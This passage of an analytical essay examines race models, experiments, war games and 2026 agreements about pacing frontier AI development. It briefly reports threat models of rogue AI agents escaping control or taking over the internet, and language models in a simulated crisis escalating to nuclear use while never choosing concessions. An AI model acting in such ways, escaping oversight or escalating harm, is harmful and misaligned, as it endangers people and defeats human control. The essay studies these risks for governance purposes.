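The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, the discount rate is 30 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoff is then 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 5 percent a year. With a hazard of 9 percent a year, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits and racing about 3.4. With a hazard of 3 percent, racing is worth more, about 4.3 years.

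Below the cutoff, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing. Above it, pacing can last if each firm can immediately see what the other is doing. If one firm sped up, its rival would too, so the first firm would gain almost no lead and would put both in danger.

But a joint race can also continue above the cutoff. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows down to the threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up all the growth from its own extra progress, (1 − *g*)α, or 10 percent a year in the example. It gets no relief in return, because its rival keeps going. If the two firms were exactly level, slowing down would not even reduce the danger, since the rival would carry on past the threshold. Between 5 and 10 percent, both pacing and racing are therefore equilibria, and both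 firms would be better off with pacing. Above 10 percent, a slight leader would slow down even on its own, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Under the pacing strategy, rivals can become level because the leader holds back. This also reverses the usual hopeful argument, in which being level makes rivals hold back. The leader could stay ahead only by racing past the safety threshold, so it may prefer to let the follower catch up. But if safety is far behind, waiting for it takes too long, and the leader races.

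### What rivals can see

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Their answers fit the range of conditions in which firms could either race or pause, and in which what each firm can see of the other matters a great deal.

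AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. In an extension of the model with the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh assume that capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, and that profits and danger begin only at release. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the illustrative figures above, if the hazard is 6 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing only if the hidden period is shorter than about ten and a half months. At 9 percent the limit is about six years, and above 10 percent they can sustain pacing however long the hidden period lasts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this period.

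This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn where everybody stands and then choose only once. A team that finds out a rival is close has a reason to take risks and no way to reward a rival for being careful. Firms that keep observing each other can respond to a rival's caution by being careful themselves. So it may be harmful for rivals to learn who is ahead but helpful for them to learn quickly who has sped up, though in practice a monitor would probably reveal both.

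Faster detection isn't always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop for good, each unsure whether the other is the kind that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

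The models leave out the security risks of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe and AI firms' need to protect commercial secrets, so they probably make transparency look easier than it would be.

### What more rivals do to speed

In most models, adding rivals makes the problem worse. Gan (2026) tries to estimate by how much in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model follows a takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower takeoff gives the labs more of it before they reach the most dangerous systems.

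| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

To see why the labs hurry, consider when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, no lab loses its place by waiting, so a month is worth it if it removes enough danger to make up for receiving the benefits later. With a discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard by at least that much. For each of *N* racing labs, the requirement is

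*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The first term is multiplied by *N* because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, while its rivals bear the rest. The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three labs, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half, so the requirement is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times as demanding as the common rule. The requirement is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four.

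The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The model's own results are the comparisons with a common rule and with other numbers of labs. Their direction holds up reasonably well under other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8 percent. But the effect of adding labs depends on how Gan counts the danger. The table assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may devote less to capability research as others join, although the total danger still rose in every case calculated.

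*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different assumption, that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Asked why a firm would do this, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from any disaster AGI caused, so it may as well try to win. This is a problem for the hopeful argument that a shared danger pushes rivals towards a deal, because the firms in this model all see the danger and race anyway.

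The two models differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the speed a common rule would set, the other two reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. If one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always slows down too. With more labs, the response depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. Nobody knows this ratio for real labs, but in the model the others slow down only if it is above three with three labs, or above eight with four.

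Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies made in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Its audits might still make the companies work harder on safety. If all three labs in the model raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent and used the rest for capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower it to 4 percent. The model can't be used to predict how well the audits would work.

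### Balances that can be broken and balances that are locked in

The labs in Gan's model start level, choose the same speed and finish together, so none of them gains an advantage over the others. They race anyway, because any lab could break this balance and get ahead by going a little faster, and would fall behind if it went a little slower.

If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, each discovery advances all the labs equally. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also adds danger through every lab's systems, so the lab takes the whole danger into account. The requirement for another month of delay drops from 8.3 percent to 0.25 percent, and the labs slow to the 69-month pace of the common rule even without such a rule. This kind of balance is locked in, because no lab can upset it through its own efforts.

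This distinction explains much of the disagreement about parity. People who expect balanced rivals to race assume that one of them can break the balance, and they are right under Preemption or in a contest over a head start. People who expect restraint often assume that rivals gain nothing by trying harder. Colombia's National Front locked in a balance by fixing each party's share of power, and the Washington Naval Treaty did so for battleships but not for cruisers.

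It would be hard to make a balance between AI developers last. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and secret research gives labs a reason to race again. Findings that American labs publish would also reach foreign rivals. The danger in Gan's model is that AI systems escape control, so the model leaves out the harm that terrorists or criminals might do with published methods. Complete openness is useful as a thought experiment, but few governments would accept it.

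A pause between countries is harder to protect when one of them could break the balance of power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that agree to stop advancing and monitor each other for cheating. The follower is six months behind and at first gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. It has less to learn from them as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

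If two countries are equally advanced, the pause holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. The exact figure depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Even where the pause can hold, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race, so they would still have to agree to pause.

### Merging projects and sharing the prize

These models treat shared control only as a policy introduced from outside, not as a choice the rivals make. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge into joint projects, because merging reduces the number of competitors and the enmity between them. They don't ask whether the teams would agree to merge. A joint project might help even if some rivals stayed out. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, partly by encouraging private firms to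 be more careful, though the project would also add another competitor to the race.

Rivals could share the profits from AI without sharing decisions. In the first model, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is enmity, and a guaranteed share of the winner's profits would in effect lower *e*. If *e* fell from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 could raise its safety level from 30 to 60 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies an agreement in which firms promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. While no clear leader has emerged, some version of the clause often makes the race safer and raises every firm's expected profits. In theory, an early clause can guarantee full safety.

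This result comes closer than the others to the claim that balance leads rivals to share. It follows the same logic as MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a deal between countries that don't know which of them will win. But the firms share money and keep control of their own systems, so each can still decide alone what to build.

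## Experiments, war games and simulations

Race models assume that rivals work out their best move, but real leaders may be overconfident or may copy what the other side did last. Researchers have therefore put people, and more recently language models, in the position of rivals to see what they do. None of the studies in this section varied how evenly matched the rivals were, so they can't show whether a balance of power makes a pact more likely. They offer some evidence about what makes players hurry or consider a deal.

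### A laboratory race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

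Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned points each round. If both chose safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. A winner who had taken risks might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

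The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules, and how often people chose unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

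At the two higher risk levels, both players would have done far better if both had stayed safe. But a tie between two safe players is easy to break, because one unsafe choice that the rival does not answer wins the whole prize at little risk. More than half of all choices were unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The data supported neither of their main preregistered hypotheses. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than people facing 60 percent. Participants' appetite for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict who would choose the unsafe option.

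The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results failed to match their model. People in that group did choose unsafe more often, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up about 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

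The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

Even the effect of the rival's move is less certain than it looks. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable model and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect reckless players being paired by chance.

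The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is even weaker. After both players in a pair had chosen safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result is significant in only one version of the full model, and barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders taking more risks. The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from that of copying a rival, since a rival usually gets ahead by choosing unsafe.

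If people do copy their rivals, restraint can spread as well as recklessness. Players in this game could see each other's moves at once, which should have made it easy to reward a careful rival, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can pace themselves. That was not enough here, though the players also could not talk or make binding promises.

The experiment is better evidence about impulses than about policy. The session took about 20 minutes and the bonus could not exceed £5. The average participant was 28 and decided alone, whereas a head of government has advisers and a head of a company has a board. The setback also resembles a failed product more than a catastrophe, because it hurt only a winner who had taken risks. A player who was behind could therefore take risks and lose nothing by it unless they went on to win. In a real race, an accident might also harm the loser,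 which should make a laggard somewhat more careful than in the game.

Both players in every pair started level, and only their own choices opened a gap. Researchers could test the effect of parity by giving one company a head start of two or three steps. They could test the appeal of a pact by letting players sign a binding agreement to split the prize. With half the prize guaranteed and a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe choice against a safe rival would earn an extra 1.4 points but carry a 10 percent risk of losing about 60. Players who signed would therefore have little temptation to choose unsafely. The experiment would show whether players with a head start refuse to sign, and how large the head start has to be before they do.

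### Tabletop exercises with human players

In tabletop exercises, players take on roles, discuss a crisis and can propose actions that a two-button experiment rules out. Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running exercises on AI rivalry, began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and was given firmer rules in 2019. Players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to develop radically transformative AI.

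Facilitators who oversaw 43 of these games over four years concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. They also saw that it is difficult to align companies' interests with those of their governments. Two governments might therefore reach a deal that their companies resist, or the companies might reach one that their governments resist.

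The lesson about cooperation concerns what a deal achieves once players have made one, not how readily they make one. It also partly reflects the game's design, because the rules and the facilitators decide how dangerous a hasty AI project is. A designer who expects races to end badly can easily write a game in which they do. The facilitators' experience can reveal problems that a model would miss, such as friction between companies and states, but it is not a controlled comparison.

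RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". According to Girven, a member of the team, it held 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds. In the sessions RAND has described in detail, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who would recommend a response to the president.

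*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of sharing control. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

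Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These concerns closely match the quantities that determine the choice between racing and pausing in Roussel and colleagues' model.

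The quantities in the model are also the ones people argue about, which is somewhat reassuring. But players voiced their beliefs and recommendations in the same discussion, so we can't tell whether the beliefs produced the recommendations or justified them. Many players also favoured steps that would speed up American companies whatever China did, including capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data.

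An entente could mean anything from regular talks to mutual limits, and it need not give China any say over American systems. More importantly, no participant could accept one on China's behalf, so the exercise could reveal a willingness to negotiate but could not produce an agreement. American officials who are ready to offer a deal may still want terms that China would refuse.

The apparent lead changes during Two Moonshots. At first China seems about to surge ahead, and then an American company claims to have reached the goal. This change might have shown how the balance of power affects players' views, but the order was fixed and the second turn also introduced a decision about supporting the company. Players spent much of their effort deciding whether to believe the technical claims at all. A real government would have the same trouble, and would have to judge whether its rival was an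 equal before deciding how to treat it.

RAND has also used games to study external pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report from the series, describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a game in which American officials respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because all the players were on the American side, they could at most decide to seek China's help. The game could not test the harder problem of whether each government would believe that the other had not launched the attack.

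RAND's participants are much closer to the people who would make such decisions than recruits for an online experiment are. But they had only two hours, and nobody would lose an election or a war because of what they recommended. An official might find it easier to suggest an entente in a game than to defend one before Congress.

### Language models as nuclear rivals

Language models can play many more rounds than busy officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. One state, Alpha, had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while its rival, Beta, had 347 warheads but a much larger army.

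Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Eight were concessions, such as proposing a ceasefire, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

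In two of the scenarios, one state is a rising challenger and the other is a declining power. Payne finds that in every game with these scenarios, models reasoned that they had to act before an opportunity closed or the balance shifted. The theory of shifting power predicts this reasoning. Claude, playing the rising side, urged bold action despite its weaker army. As the declining side, it argued that it could not appear weak while other countries were watching.

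The scenario's wording encouraged these conclusions. Claude justified its boldness by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". According to the scenario, the declining power would face a cascade of challenges around the world if it backed down, and the rising power would confirm its subordination if it failed. A model that repeats this reasoning has followed its instructions, and may also be drawing on the books about power transitions in its training data.

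Neither state was actually a rising power. Both started every game with the same forces, whichever one the scenario described as overtaking the other, and those forces changed only through fighting. The game set no rate at which power would shift, so it could not test Powell's rule about when bargaining breaks down. Payne treats faster escalation by aggressors as strong support for the idea that rising powers take risks, but Alpha was the designated aggressor in every game, even when the scenario described it as declining.

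The deadlines provide better evidence about closing windows of opportunity, because the game enforced them. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, set between 12 and 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its peak escalation was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and threatening the rival's cities when there was one. Rivals that had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 did not predict the change.

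If human leaders behaved similarly, a state that had kept a pause for years might abandon it abruptly once it believed a rival was about to win permanently. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another, partial victory was impossible. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

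The rules also largely explain why nobody made concessions. In each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, so a side that conceded lost territory unless its rival conceded as much. The available actions did not include a joint project, a treaty or an agreed division of the disputed territory. A state could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as its rival did not do the same in that turn. The scoring therefore removed most of the danger that keeps real nuclear powers in balance, and with it the main reason to settle.

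In games between copies of the same model, the players were equally skilled, though the states they led were still unequal. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The scenarios differed, one being about a shift in power and the other about alliances, so this comparison is loose too. Still, equally skilled players did not consistently behave the same way.

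Payne argues that the models were doing more than reciting Cold War history, because they behaved differently from one another. This is plausible, but it doesn't make them good stand-ins for people. In an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The tournament is more useful as a warning about the advice leaders might get from AI systems. A government that asked a model like these for options in a crisis might never hear the case for a concession. However, newer models could behave quite differently, as could the same models if a treaty were among their options.

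## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow AI development, and the leaders of four competing labs all endorsed a slower pace on one Saturday. Six companies signed safety commitments with the US president, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these steps gives one rival a vote, a veto or a share of ownership in another's systems, and most were talks that created no obligations.

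### Calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI will automate AI research and that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

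The signatories also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models, and warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Leaders of three rival companies replied the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called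 the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of the three named a speed or a date.

Under Amodei's plan, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), each leading lab would give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch its safety practices much as an employee would. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

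Amodei also wants agreements with authoritarian governments, which he ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent, so even the most ambitious part of his plan would limit both sides without having them share control.

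Amodei thinks that until China agrees to slow down too, American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. As an illustration, if they were six months ahead and dropped to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, and the Chinese companies would catch up after a year. If the Americans slowed down by only a fifth, catching up would take 30 months. If the two sides started level, the Americans would fall behind at once. By this reasoning, a lead gives companies room to be careful, as in the race models where parity is dangerous, and a balance with China would leave American companies less room.

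Only the promise to admit evaluators went beyond words of support. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators could one day verify that companies are keeping to mutual limits, but the companies have not yet agreed on any.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their statements would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The dare is a weak test of sincerity, because a company that sincerely wants to slow down, but only if its rivals do, would also fail it.

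In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It then proposed that everyone slow down together. This is consistent with the world that Roussel and his co-authors call Trust, where each side will pause only if its rival does. But a company that wanted to keep racing and look responsible might do the same. We could tell these motives apart only if somebody offered Anthropic a joint limit that its rivals would keep.

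The endorsements also brought legal trouble. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a new antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. American antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors to restrict what they produce. But four executives can agree with an essay without agreeing with each other to do anything, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies went further than their public statements.

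A real mutual limit would carry more legal risk than those statements, which is one reason companies might want an antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Their suspicion resembles Przeworski's warning about cartels of incumbents. It has some merit, since the companies that would set a common pace would also profit if newcomers had to follow it.

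### The White House Accord and a dispute over measurement

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are final.

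The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for breaking it. It also leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. Hiring an auditor doesn't give a company's competitors any say over its models. The accord still counts as talks without obligations under the definitions used here, but it is more concrete than the September endorsements because it has dates, and outsiders should be able to find out in January who hired an auditor.

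On 30 November, OpenAI came closer to proposing a mutual limit. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

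Such a limit needs a number that every lab can measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For *N* words, if the model gave the *i*-th correct word a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. (In practice, labs count fragments of words.) Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and a lab would need to demonstrate its safeguards before going below it.

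Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it better at them without making it better at predicting text.

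If the labs capped perplexity, they would probably compete through reinforcement learning instead, much as the naval powers turned from battleships to cruisers. Using several measures at once might work better, though each extra measure would give the labs something else to argue about.

Still, the exchange was modest progress. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July request for technical tools, and by December they were disagreeing in public about a specific one. Anthropic also gave its competitors some information about its models. Any mutual limit would need far more disclosure, and someone other than the companies to check the figures.

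### Talks between the United States and China

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that, according to a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade talks. President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and when the visit ended, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

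The White House and the Chinese State Council issued almost identical announcements about their AI talks, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council called them the AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

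Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. No published rule therefore required either government to disclose an accident.

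The November exchange was supposed to fill these gaps. Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's article, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), gives three likely topics:

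- The governments could define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- They could bring AI into wider exchanges in which more countries have a voice.

The second topic matters most for this question because a duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, would be binding, unlike an offer to talk.

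It is not clear that this exchange ever took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to another department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The talks were still pending on 17 November. A week later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks were still scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a date, participants or a result. The governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but it does not seem to have produced agreed definitions or reporting rules.

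The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding about military AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from that interview. One is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The other is that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. If a president ordered a war and an AI system then picked individual targets on its own, that would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

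In public, Xi said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Even with a detailed text, compliance would be difficult to verify, because a foreign inspector could hardly tell an officer who had weighed a decision from one who approved whatever the system recommended.

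The understanding also had a precedent in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both promises are mutual limits, but they are easy to make, since few leaders want a machine to start a war without them.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the US-China talks did not commit either government to slow AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety in Shenzhen, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

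### Chip controls and accusations of copying

The United States kept trying to hold China back in AI while the two countries negotiated, though it eased some chip controls and tightened others. In the about six months before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington eased some export controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days after that meeting, Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia on its export blacklist.

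Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy. China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and Bessent thought it was "probably many years behind."

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies also issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can help a developer that is behind narrow the capability gap. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

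Controls and accusations like these suggest that the American government wants to protect its lead rather than trade it for a share in joint decisions. In the interview about military AI, Bessent called the technological lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A pact is still possible, as the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the SALT talks.

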